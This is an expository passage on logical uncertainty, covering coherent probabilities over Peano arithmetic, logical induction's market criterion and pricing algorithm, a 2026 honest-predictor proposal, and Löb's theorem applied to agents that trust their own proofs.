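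The statement "for every n, there is a pair of primes above n that differ by 2" has two quantifiers, "for every" and "there is". Each instance fixes n and has the form "there is such a pair above n".

- If the pair exists, PA can prove this by checking it, so the instance has probability 1.
- If no pair exists, then "every pair of numbers above n fails the test" is a true general statement that a calculation can check case by case. It has probability 1 by the argument about sums of primes, so the instance has probability 0.

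The agent is therefore right about every instance, and Gaifman's condition makes it right about the whole statement. Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one that puts finitely many layers of "for every" and "there is" in front of a statement that a calculation can check. Mercier and colleagues repeat the argument for each layer to show that the agent assigns probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one, including sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes.

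A theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski then shows that an agent cannot attain these probabilities. Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the code numbers of the true sentences. If a formula True(x) did this, logicians could construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "True(x) does not hold of the code number of L". True(x) would then hold of L's code number exactly when L is false, which contradicts the assumption that it picks out the true sentences.

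No formula of arithmetic can define the agent's probabilities. If one did, "x has probability 1" would define truth in arithmetic, and Tarski proved that impossible. This is a much stronger limitation than being uncomputable. The set of programs that eventually halt is uncomputable, for example, but a formula of arithmetic can define it.

### Why dropping the condition takes some care

Gaifman and Marc Snir already recognized the difficulty in a 1982 paper about a language that adds words for observable properties to arithmetic. They therefore counted probabilities as definable if a formula defines them for simple empirical sentences, such as "the fiftieth swan is white", and for combinations of these with "and", "or" and "not". Given their axioms, these values determine the probabilities of all other sentences in the language.

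Mercier and colleagues object that this removes the reason for including arithmetic. The formula covers only sentences with no arithmetical content beyond the numbers that label the objects. One could extend it to arithmetical sentences with a limited number of layers, but the extension could be computable only for sentences whose quantifiers all have fixed upper limits.

Gaifman and Snir also cannot avoid Gaifman's condition by deleting it from their axioms. The only objects in their possible worlds are the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, so "There is an x such that A(x)" is true in exactly the worlds where A(0), A(1) or some later instance is true. Mercier and colleagues prove that Gaifman's condition follows from this and the other axioms.

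They therefore define coherence by what PA can prove instead of by what is true of the ordinary numbers. The agent must give PA's theorems probability 1. If PA proves that two sentences cannot both be true, the probability the agent gives to "one or the other is true" must equal the sum of their probabilities. The possible worlds now include structures that satisfy PA's axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. A general statement can hold for every ordinary number and still fail for one of the extras.

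For example, Kurt Gödel showed that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove the general statement that no number codes a proof of a contradiction from PA's axioms. Yet PA can prove this for each individual number. An agent that does not satisfy Gaifman's condition can be certain of every instance and give the general statement a probability of 0.9. The drawback is that its confidence in the general statement need not approach 1 as it checks more cases.

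### Coherent probabilities in the limit

With these weaker axioms, Mercier and colleagues can construct coherent probabilities that are computable in the limit. Their construction uses an observation that Solomon Feferman published in 1960.

1. List all the sentences of the language in some order, and start with the theorems of PA.
2. Take the next sentence on the list. If the sentences chosen so far do not refute it, add it to them. If they do, add its negation.
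3. Repeat step 2 for every sentence on the list.

The result is a completion of PA, a consistent set of sentences that contains all of PA's theorems and, for every sentence in the language, either that sentence or its negation. Giving probability 1 to every sentence in the set and 0 to every other sentence satisfies the axioms of probability.

A program cannot carry out step 2 exactly, because it would have to search through infinitely many proofs before concluding that no refutation exists. But it can make a series of guesses. At stage t, it checks only the first t possible proofs and accepts a sentence unless one of them refutes it. If it later finds a refutation, it changes its guess and reconsiders the sentences further down the list. The guess for each sentence eventually stops changing.

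An agent that assigns every statement a probability of 0 or 1 could never learn anything, because conditionalization does not change those probabilities. Mercier and colleagues solve this by mixing several completions, each starting from Peano arithmetic and different empirical facts.

| Completion starts from PA and | Weight |
|---|---|
| Swan 1 is white and swan 2 is white | 0.5 |
| Swan 1 is white and swan 2 is not | 0.2 |
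| Neither swan is white | 0.3 |

The probability of any sentence is the total weight of the completions that contain it. The agent gives probability 0.5 to the second swan being white. If it sees that the first is white, this rises to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The mixture and its conditional probabilities, where defined, are still computable in the limit.

Abram Demski described a more varied mixture in 2012. In his method, the program draws sentences at random, favouring short ones, and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the set.

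Mixing completions of PA can also produce uncertainty about arithmetical statements that PA does not settle, if the completions disagree about them. But every mixture gives probability 1 to the correct value of the digit of π, because PA proves that value and every completion therefore contains it.

### No usable error bound

The agent never sees these final probabilities. It has only the program's current guess, and it cannot tell how good that guess is.

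The program starts with a guess of 1 for the first sentence on the list and changes the guess to 0 only if it finds a refutation. If the guess is still 1 after a million steps, either PA does not refute the sentence or the program has not yet reached the refutation. No program can compute in general how long to wait before trusting the guess, because it could then decide which sentences PA refutes. A wrong guess also has the largest possible error, since it is 1 when the right value is 0.

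Guesses about later sentences are even less stable, because each change to an earlier choice can cause them to change again. The guess for the nth sentence can change up to 2ⁿ − 1 times, which is 1,023 times for the tenth. Knowing this maximum does not help much, because there is no limit on how long the last change may take to come.

Many statistical methods also give the right answer only in the limit, but their rates of convergence are known. A pollster, for example, can calculate how much a larger sample will reduce the likely error. Mercier and colleagues point out that no similar rate is available for probabilities computable only in the limit. They conclude that such probabilities are as useless to finite beings as ones that arithmetic cannot define.

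Two programs that converge on the same probabilities can still make very different guesses along the way, and one program's guesses may be much more useful than the other's.

### Why no program can compute coherent probabilities

Mercier and colleagues prove that no coherent probabilities over arithmetic are computable, even without Gaifman's condition. They show that a program for computing such probabilities could be used to compute a completion of PA.

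Suppose a program can calculate the probability of any sentence to any accuracy. The agent again goes through a list of all sentences, keeping a conjunction C of those it has chosen so far and making sure that P(C) stays above zero. For the next sentence A, the axioms give

P(C) = P(C ∧ A) + P(C ∧ ¬A).

At least one of the two terms on the right must be above zero, so if the agent calculates both with increasing accuracy, it will eventually be sure that one of them is. For example, an estimate of 0.004 with an error of at most 0.001 would be enough. The agent then adds A or ¬A to its conjunction accordingly and moves on to the next sentence.

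In this way, the agent decides every sentence. PA never refutes the conjunction of the chosen sentences, because a coherent agent gives probability 0 to anything PA refutes. The chosen sentences therefore form a completion of PA, and a program can compute whether any given sentence belongs to it.

Gödel's methods show that no program can decide membership in a completion T of PA. If one could, each of its calculations would correspond to a proof in PA. There would then be a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "D is not in T".

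- If D is in T, PA proves that D is in T and therefore proves ¬D. T contains all of PA's theorems, so it contains both D and ¬D and is inconsistent.
- If D is not in T, PA proves that D is not in T and therefore proves D. T must then contain D after all.

Either way there is a contradiction, so the program that computes the probabilities cannot exist.

The result also rules out guesses that only rise towards the right value. These would be useful because each guess would be a lower bound. But P(A) = 1 − P(¬A), so rising lower bounds on P(¬A) give falling upper bounds on P(A). With both, the agent could calculate P(A) to any accuracy, which the result shows is impossible.

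No program can give every theorem probability 1 and also make P(A) and P(¬A) add up to 1 for every sentence A. Mercier and colleagues find this unsurprising in retrospect, because no program can decide which sentences are theorems. That is only part of the explanation, because a program can meet either condition alone. It can meet the first by giving every sentence probability 1, and the second by giving every sentence probability 1/2.

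The theorem concerns a single assignment of probabilities, unlike the limit Abadi and Halpern found for first-order probability logic, which concerns what holds under every assignment.

### A weaker language

An agent that needs computable probabilities must give something up, such as some of the expressiveness of its language. If it treats every sentence without "and", "or" or "not" at the top level as atomic, it can give each an independent probability of 1/2. A program can then compute the probabilities of the other sentences, and the agent obeys the axioms as far as propositional logic is concerned. But it also gives "1 + 1 = 2" a probability of 1/2, and it learns nothing about the next swan from seeing a thousand white ones. Mercier and colleagues remark that ignoring the logical relations between sentences defeats the purpose of using a logical language.

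One can also keep the logic and weaken the arithmetic. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is decidable. Its axioms prove or refute every sentence, so a program can compute the only coherent probabilities, which are all 0 or 1. But these probabilities cannot represent uncertainty about a long calculation, which was Savage's original problem.

Mercier and colleagues note that many hypotheses in physics and other sciences use real and complex analysis, which first-order arithmetic may not be able to express, so a truly useful theory may need a stronger language.

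### Impossible worlds

The agent can instead keep the language and allow worlds that contain undiscovered contradictions, as Hintikka proposed for epistemic logic. For the digit of π, it could use ten worlds, one for each possible digit, each with a weight of 0.1. Nine are impossible, but the agent does not know which. When it computes the digit, it removes the nine impossible worlds, just as a robot rules out rooms.

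The difficulty is deciding which impossible worlds to allow. If any set of sentences counts as a world, A and B can both be true in a world where "A and B" is false, so the weights need not respect any logical relation. If only consistent sets count, the agent must again be logically omniscient.

Mercier and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which the agent need not know every theorem but must satisfy

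P(B | A, A → B) = 1.

An agent that has learned A and that A implies B can conclude B. This is close to the condition Garber placed on "h implies e".

Even this condition could make an agent omniscient again if the agent starts out certain of too much. In some standard versions of logic, every theorem can be derived from the axioms by repeatedly inferring B from A and A → B, so an agent certain of all the axioms would be certain of all the theorems. To avoid this, the model has to distinguish the steps the agent has taken from those it could take.

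### Incoherence at every finite stage

A third option is to let the agent's probabilities be incoherent at every stage and require coherence only in the limit. This is Good's idea with a program that specifies how the probabilities change. Demski's method also fits this option, because a program can approximate the method's probabilities by searching for contradictions among the randomly drawn sentences.

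Some coherent sets of probabilities cannot be the limit of any program's probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the probabilities Hutter and colleagues proposed, which satisfy Gaifman's condition, have no computable approximation. Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that even a weaker requirement forces a trade-off. If a program's probabilities converge on a coherent limit that gives 1 to every true general statement whose cases a calculation can check, they will converge on 0 for some true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that x and y pass a given check", where a calculation can carry out the check.

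Convergence also does very little to constrain what the agent believes along the way. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) notes that an approximation can give a theorem any probability until it proves the theorem, and then switch to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program whose output the agent has not yet computed. Until it finishes the calculation, the agent could be certain that the output is 0 and also certain that it is 1, and still be coherent in the limit. A good reasoner would see that the two claims exclude each other and give them probabilities that add up to at most 1.

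Convergence also doesn't require the agent to use statistics. If a quarter of similar mathematical statements have turned out to be true, a probability near 0.25 seems right for the next one, at least until the agent knows more. In their paper on the Benford test, Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that learns such frequencies. If no quick calculation can distinguish the first digits of the enormous numbers in the test from random draws from Benford's distribution, the algorithm's probabilities for a leading 1 approach 0.301. But they did not try to make its probabilities coherent in the limit. Logical induction learns such frequencies and is coherent in the limit, though its probabilities can also be incoherent at finite stages.

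## How does logical induction assign probabilities before a proof is found?

Requiring an agent's probabilities to be coherent only in the limit lets it be uncertain about unproved theorems, but barely constrains its beliefs in the meantime. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, adds a constraint based on betting. Only a logically omniscient agent can avoid every Dutch book, because a bookmaker may know a theorem that the agent does not. Logical induction therefore allows the agent to lose some money to such bookmakers, as long as no bookmaker with a reasonably fast program can keep winning without limit.

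### A market in sentences

Each day, the agent sets a price from $0 to $1 for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share of a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the agent must buy or sell shares at these prices. The price of a sentence is the agent's degree of belief in it. If a share of Goldbach's conjecture costs 75 cents on day 100, the agent gives the conjecture a probability of 0.75 on that day.

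A separate program, called the deductive process, slowly lists theorems. Each day's list is finite and includes everything on the previous day's list. For Peano arithmetic (PA), the list on day n could contain every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols. This list is the agent's only source of information about which sentences are true.

The bookmakers are programs called traders. On day n, a trader must produce a trading strategy for that day within a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The strategy is a formula that takes the prices up to and including that day's and gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell. The formula must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price changes those numbers only slightly. A trader may sell shares it does not own, receiving the price now and owing $1 per share if the sentence is true.

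A trader can make money without any information about whether a sentence is true. For example, one simple trader buys whichever of A and "not not A" has the lower price and sells the other. It makes money whenever the two prices differ.

### The criterion

To tell whether a trader is winning, we must value its shares in sentences that the deductive process has not settled. A possible world on day n makes every sentence either true or false, follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes every theorem listed by day n true. Many of these worlds are impossible worlds of the kind Hintikka proposed, because they contain contradictions that the deductive process has not yet exposed. As the list of theorems grows, it rules out more of these worlds.

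A trader's worth in a world is its cash plus the value its shares would have there. The trader exploits the market if its worth, taken over every day and every world possible on that day, has a lower bound but no upper bound, so that its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are limited. A computable sequence of daily prices satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it, and an agent with such prices is a logical inductor.

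Suppose an agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 every day, and the deductive process lists this theorem on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. By day 9 it has spent $4.50, which it would lose if the sentence were false. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 in every possible world, so the trader gains 50 cents on each share. By day 1,000 its net worth is $500. Its net worth never falls below −$4.50 and rises without limit, so the trader exploits the market.

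Traders can also profit from sentences that the deductive process never settles. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but doesn't prove or refute either sentence alone. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, every remaining world has at least one of the two true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

A finite gain does not count as exploitation. For example, a trader whose program contains the 87,653rd digit of π can profit by buying shares in the right answer at 10 cents from an agent that has not calculated the digit. The agent still satisfies the criterion if it raises the price soon enough to keep the trader's total gain finite.

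### A trader that buys unproved theorems

The criterion makes some probabilities rise long before a proof is found. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA cannot prove this for all inputs at once. Let sentence n state that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Each sentence is quick to write down and can be proved in PA by running the program, but the run may take a very long time.

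Suppose the agent always prices sentence n at 0.40 on day n, and the deductive process lists sentence n on day n². A simple trader could buy one share of sentence n on each day n and gain 60 cents whenever a proof arrived, but its possible losses would have no limit. By day 100 it would have spent $40 and only ten of the sentences would have been proved, so it would be worth −$30 in a world where the other 90 are false. By day 10,000 it would be worth −$3,900 in a world where all the unproved sentences it had bought are false.

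A more careful trader holds at most one unproved share at a time. It buys its first share on day 2, waits for the proof, and then buys a share of that day's sentence.

| Day of purchase | Day of proof | Lowest possible worth before the proof | Worth after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −$0.40 | $0.60 |
| 4 | 16 | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| 16 | 256 | $0.80 | $1.80 |
| 256 | 65,536 | $1.40 | $2.40 |

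This trader can never lose more than 40 cents, and it gains another 60 cents with every proof. The waits for proofs become longer, but they always end, so its gains have no limit. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep its prices at 0.40.

The same argument works for any fixed price below 1. At 0.99, the trader would gain only a cent per proof, but its total gains would still have no limit. The price of sentence n on day n must therefore approach 1 as n grows, so the agent will eventually be nearly certain of each new sentence long before its proof is found. On day 1,000, for example, the proof of sentence 1,000 is still 999,000 days away, though the criterion does not determine whether the agent is already nearly certain by then.

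A real trader may not have time to check the whole list of theorems each day, so it checks as much as it can and treats a sentence as unproved until it finds it there. This only delays its purchases. Its orders must also vary continuously with the price, so it might buy a full share at 0.98 or less, nothing at 0.99 or more, and a fraction of a share in between.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the agent to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy had good reason to trust the next one before he could prove it.

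### How the algorithm finds its prices

For any deductive process, Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that computes prices satisfying the criterion. It has four steps:

1. **List the traders.** The algorithm goes through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. If the program does not produce a valid strategy within its limit, it makes no trade that day. Trader number k starts trading on day k, so the algorithm only has to run n traders on day n.
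2. **Give them budgets.** For every trader and every whole number b, the algorithm creates a version of the trader that can never lose more than b dollars. It does this by scaling down any trade that could exceed the budget in some possible world. If the original trader never risks b dollars, the two make identical trades.
3. **Combine them.** The algorithm multiplies the trades of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds up the results. Garrabrant and colleagues call the combined trader a trading firm. The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the firm can never lose more than that.
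4. **Set the prices.** On day n, the algorithm chooses prices at which the firm's trades that day can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

The firm's total gain is then always below $1, the sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …. If some trader could exploit the market, one of its budgeted versions could too. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of that version's unlimited gains and could lose at most $2 on everything else, so its own gains would have no limit. Since the firm's gains stay below $1, no trader exploits the market.

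A fixed-point argument shows that suitable prices exist for the last step, even though the prices depend on the firm's trades and the trades depend on the prices. The argument takes any prices for the sentences the firm trades that day and adjusts them. Each price rises by the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or falls by the number it would sell, without going above 1 or below 0. This adjustment is continuous because the strategies are continuous. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged, so the adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged.

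A price stays the same only if the firm makes no trade in the sentence, buys shares at $1, or sells them at $0. None of these can make a profit in any world.

For example, suppose only two traders trade a sentence with price p. One buys 0.9 − p shares and has weight 1/4, and the other buys 0.3 − p shares and has weight 1/8, where a negative number means selling. At a price of 0.70, the first buys 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05 shares and the second sells 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.05 shares. The firm's total order is zero, so the price stays at 0.70, which is the average of 0.9 and 0.3 weighted by 1/4 and 1/8. A trader that has lost most of its budget can only place small orders, so it has less influence on later prices.

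Without continuity, such a price might not exist. For example, if a trader bought one share whenever the price was below 0.50 and sold one whenever it was 0.50 or above, every price below 0.50 would be too low and every other price too high.

The exact fixed point may not be rational, so the program approximates it by trying one list of fractions after another until it finds one at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Each check takes a finite time because the firm trades finitely many sentences and only their truth values matter.

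### What the prices converge to

Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of their results by describing a trader that would exploit any market without the desired property. These results apply to every logical inductor, not only to their algorithm.

The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining at least 20 cents per cycle without ever holding more than one share.

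**Coherence.** The limiting prices obey the probability axioms and give every theorem probability 1. Suppose PA proves that A and B cannot both be true, but the limiting prices are 0.30 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.50 for "A or B". Once the prices have nearly settled and the deductive process has shown that A and B exclude each other, a trader can sell one share each of A and B for a total of 60 cents and buy a share of "A or B" for 50 cents. The payout it owes on A and B always equals the payout it receives on "A or B", so it gains 10 cents a day.

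If PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the sentence's limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price approached 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, the next for at most 25 cents, and so on, halving the limit each time. It would spend no more than $1 in total and own an unlimited number of shares. Since the sentence would remain true in some possible world, the trader's possible gains would have no limit. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the limiting price, and this bound is higher for sentences that a short program can produce.

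Because the agent never becomes certain of an undecided sentence, it can later condition on that sentence. Its conditional prices are then those of a logical inductor whose deductive process also lists the sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if a program can list an infinite set of axioms, and the axioms are consistent with the theory, the probability that they are all true stays above some positive number.

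This allows the agent to learn about the outside world as well as mathematics. Suppose the language contains a sentence for each future reading of a sensor, and the theory implies nothing about those readings. The limiting prices of a logical inductor then give every finite sequence of readings at least a fixed fraction of the probability given by a predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. His predictor considers every computable pattern in a sequence and gives simpler patterns more weight, but no program can compute its predictions.

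### Patterns learned before the proofs

Other methods, including Demski's random choice of consistent sentences, also become coherent in the limit. Logical induction differs mainly in its guarantees about prices before the limit.

If every sentence in a sequence is a theorem, and a program can write down sentence n in time polynomial in n, then the probability that a logical inductor assigns to sentence n on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. If every sentence is refutable instead, the probability approaches 0.

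The result also holds when sentences are paired with days differently. If a program can write down sentence n in polynomial time, it can also write down sentence n² in polynomial time, so the result applies to the sequence of sentences 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. For large enough n, the agent will therefore be nearly certain of sentence n² by day n.

Logical induction also constrains the prices of sentences that exclude one another. The slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n, so exactly one of three sentences about its output is true. The agent may be unable to tell which, but their prices on day n must add up to nearly 1 once n is large enough. If the total kept falling to 0.90, a trader could buy one share of each sentence for 90 cents and later receive $1. An agent can be coherent in the limit and still be certain both that an uncomputed output is 0 and that it is 1. A logical inductor may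 make this mistake, but only on finitely many inputs when each day's price is for that day's input.

The result extends to other linear relations between truth values. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices will eventually add up to about 3, even if no fast program can identify the three true sentences. If each sentence A in one sequence implies the corresponding sentence B in another, the price of B will eventually be at least about as high as the price of A.

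These results also cover some questions about programs that never stop. Suppose a program runs forever, but PA cannot prove this. The probability that a logical inductor assigns to "the program stops" then approaches a limit above 0. Now let sentence n be "the program stops within f(n) steps", where f is any computable function, however fast it grows. Each sentence can be written down without calculating f(n), and PA disproves it with a proof that traces the program's first f(n) steps. The probability assigned to sentence n on day n therefore approaches 0 as n grows.

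### Sequences that look random

Savage's example was a digit of π that nobody has calculated. A sequence of statements about such digits includes both true and false ones, so the result about theorems does not apply. The agent should instead assign each statement a probability equal to the frequency with which similar statements are true.

Let sentence n state that the digit of π at position g(n) is a 7, where g grows extremely fast. Garrabrant and colleagues use the Ackermann function, whose values soon become too large to write out. The positions must grow quickly because a program can calculate the nth digit of π in time polynomial in n. If sentence n were about the nth digit, a trader could calculate that digit and trade on it, and the prices would have to approach the right answers.

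The result applies if the sequence looks random to fast programs, meaning that one-tenth of the sentences picked out by any polynomial-time rule are true in the long run, provided the rule picks infinitely many. The rule may use the market's own prices. The price of sentence n on day n then approaches 0.10. If the price kept falling to 0.06, a trader could buy at those times, and about one in ten of its shares would pay $1, giving an average gain of 4 cents per share. As before, the trader would have to limit the number of shares it held in unproved sentences.

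Garrabrant and colleagues assume that remote digits of π look random in this sense. The probability of 0.10 for each sentence is temporary and moves to 0 or 1 once the deductive process settles the digit.

The result concerns infinite sequences, so it guarantees nothing about Savage's single digit. A logical inductor could assign probability 0.99 to "the 87,653rd digit is a 7" for a million days before finding the right answer.

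Logical inductors are also well calibrated in a limited sense. Suppose there are infinitely many sentences to which the agent assigns a probability of about 0.80, each on its own day, and PA proves or disproves every one. If the proportion of these sentences that are true approaches a limit, that limit is about 0.80.

But the proportion of true sentences may never approach a limit. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a different unpredictable digit of π determines whether the sentences in each block are all true or all false. The agent should assign every sentence a probability of 0.50. If the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If the next block of 10,000 is false, the proportion falls to 10% or less. An agent with reasonable probabilities would therefore look badly calibrated most of the time. Garrabrant and colleagues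 prove a stronger result for cases where the agent gets feedback. If a fast program can settle each sentence before the agent has to assign a probability to the next, the average difference between the agent's probabilities and the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) approaches zero.

### Computable prices with an uncomputable limit

Mercier and colleagues proved that no coherent probabilities over arithmetic are computable. Logical induction is consistent with this result because its prices are computable each day but coherent only in the limit.

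Each day, the algorithm assigns fractions as prices to a finite list of sentences, and every other sentence has a price of 0. Infinitely many theorems therefore have a price of 0 every day, along with their negations. The listed prices may also be incoherent, as long as no trader can profit from this forever.

The limiting prices are coherent, so no program can compute them. They are still computable in the limit, because a program computes each day's prices, and those prices converge to the limiting ones.

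The limiting prices also cannot satisfy Gaifman's condition. For example, PA proves each instance of its own consistency but not the general statement, so each instance has a limiting price of 1 and the general statement has one below 1.

### Running time and missing guarantees

The algorithm is far too slow to use. Each day it must run more traders and search through lists of prices without guidance, and the number of worlds it may have to check for each list doubles with every additional sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a running time, because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions.

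The algorithm may also learn slowly from a useful trader, because trader k has a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ. In the proof above, the firm gains less than $1 in total and loses at most $2 on the other traders' trades, so trader k with a budget of b dollars gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. The careful trader in the table needs a budget of $1 and gains 60 cents per proof, so it can make fewer than 10 × 2ᵏ successful purchases at 0.40. If it is number 100 on the list, the bound is about 10³¹ purchases, and a trader whose program takes even 30 characters would come far later in most lists. The bound also doesn't limit the number of days between purchases.

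The criterion guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day. If we replace a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, even the first trillion, with arbitrary numbers, it is still a logical inductor, because the change affects a trader's gains by only a finite amount.

No better definition of a logical inductor could provide a general deadline for a theorem's price to come close to 1. A program that could calculate a deadline for any theorem and any degree of closeness could also decide which sentences are theorems, because the price of any other sentence has a limit below 1 and would eventually miss a deadline. The same obstacle applies to the guesses that converge on a completion of PA.

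The prices also depend on the order in which the deductive process lists theorems. The criterion is relative to a particular process, which determines which worlds are possible each day and so how much the traders can risk. In the table, the proof for a purchase on day n arrives on day n², and the trader makes its fifth gain around day 4.3 billion. If each proof arrived the day after the purchase, the fifth gain would come within a week. An agent learns a pattern faster if the first instances are easy to prove, even if the process eventually lists the same theorems. For sentences that PA does not settle, the general results bound the limiting prices but do not fix them, so different orders, or different lists of traders, may lead to different probabilities.

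A logical inductor's price changes can be hard to explain. In 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, and many mathematicians became more confident that infinitely many pairs differ by 2. A logical inductor could also respond to such a theorem, but its new price would come from the combined orders of a huge number of traders. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that their algorithm's belief updates are not very transparent and that a more principled account might be possible.

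Logical induction also leaves some of the earlier problems about limited reasoners unsolved. Savage wanted to know when a calculation is worth the effort, but the algorithm cannot choose which sentences to work on, so someone who cares only about Goldbach's conjecture cannot make it focus on that. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only a weak solution to the problem of old evidence. Their algorithm gets better at finding patterns in data it already has, but it finds them by trying every fast program rather than by constructing a theory, as Einstein did.

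They also leave open what the agent should believe about the consequences of a false mathematical statement. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, mathematicians could sensibly say what would follow if it were false. A logical inductor's probability for the theorem's negation converges to 0, so nothing guarantees that its conditional probabilities given that negation are reasonable.

The framework does not require this algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a market restricted to one area of mathematics and a small collection of very fast traders, using standard optimization methods to find approximate prices. This market would lose some of the guarantees, because it would have fewer traders to detect its mistakes. The researchers leave open the empirical question of whether it would learn logical patterns well.

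### Uses of the idea in 2026

The criterion also gives an agent a form of trust in its own future beliefs, and recent work has drawn on it for reasoning about other agents. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, discusses programs that can read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. One such program cooperates only if it can prove within its time limit that its opponent will. The proof search either succeeds or fails, so the program cannot represent that cooperation is likely but unproved. Levine proposes logical induction as a precise way to represent this, with the probability of "the opponent cooperates" changing as the deductive process lists more theorems.

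The guarantees only partly fit this use. If an agent meets an endless series of opponents whose code a fast program can write down, the agent will learn any quickly computable pattern in which of them provably cooperate. But the probability it assigns to the claim that a single unfamiliar opponent provably cooperates could be anything. Levine's open problem for such programs is about how long their proofs need to be, not about how to make logical induction faster.

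*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same kind of uncertainty without a market. It proposes an AI system that estimates the probabilities of statements in ordinary language, mathematics and computer code. Its targets are the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give after conditioning on all its data. If the data determine whether a statement is true, the target is 0 or 1, even if working this out would take an enormous calculation. Bengio and colleagues don't assume that the system recognizes such statements, so it may give them probabilities between 0 and 1. They treat this as uncertainty caused by too little computation.

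More computation can reduce the uncertainty before there is a full proof. A second component of the system suggests intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch. The system estimates how likely these are to be true and averages over them to get a new probability for the original statement. A good sketch might raise the probability of a conjecture well above the system's immediate guess.

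Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computation, the system's answers approach their targets and unjustified confidence becomes vanishingly rare. Like the results about logical inductors, these claims hold only in the limit. For practical use, the researchers suggest leaving a safety margin for errors and having the system decline to answer when it is very uncertain.

The two approaches differ in what counts as a good answer before the calculation is finished. For Bengio and colleagues, the target probability for "this remote digit of π is a 7" is 0 or 1, so 0.10 reflects an approximation error that more computation should remove. In logical induction, 0.10 is the probability the agent should come to assign to such claims over a long sequence of digits if no fast program can predict them.

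## Can an agent that reasons by proof trust its own proofs?

A logical inductor gives probabilities to statements whose proofs it has not yet seen. An agent may also learn that a proof exists without seeing it, for example from an assistant that uses the same axioms. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, shows why an agent that accepts only what it can prove often cannot make the natural inference that the statement is therefore true.

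### Löb's theorem

□A means that PA proves A, so □A → A means that if PA proves A, then A is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □A → A only if it proves A. Levine explains that the theorem concerns what PA can prove about itself, which may be less than what we believe about PA from outside.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and means "if this sentence is provable, then A". Gödel's coding method yields such a sentence for any A, so PA proves L ↔ (□L → A), where ↔ stands for "if and only if". The proof also uses necessitation, the distribution axiom and positive introspection, which hold for □ as they do for K. If PA proves □A → A, then it also proves every line of this table.

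| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → A) | Construction of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → A)) | Necessitation, from line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → A) | Distribution, from line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □A) | Distribution, from line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Positive introspection |
| 6 | □L → □A | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □A → A | Assumption |
| 8 | □L → A | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Lines 1 and 8 |
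| 10 | □L | Necessitation, from line 9 |
| 11 | A | Lines 8 and 10 |

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If A is "0 = 1", then □A → A means that PA does not prove 0 = 1, i.e. that PA is consistent. PA can therefore prove its own consistency only if it proves 0 = 1.

Suppose again that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. PA can prove this by calculation, but if PA is consistent, it cannot prove "if PA proves that the digit is a 3, then it is a 3". If it did, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that the digit is a 3, which would make it inconsistent. So even though PA proves the right answer, it cannot prove that it does not also prove a wrong one.

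Löb's theorem applies to any system that includes PA and whose axioms a program can list, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If such a system is consistent, it cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

### Knowing that a proof exists

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine that may perform an action only after proving a statement A. The machine builds an assistant that uses the same axioms, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows that A is provable (□A), but it cannot infer A from this. It has to get the proof from the assistant and check every line, although it already knows that the proof will pass.

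The machine has the same problem with its own proofs. It may find a short proof that A is provable when the proof of A itself is too long to write out.

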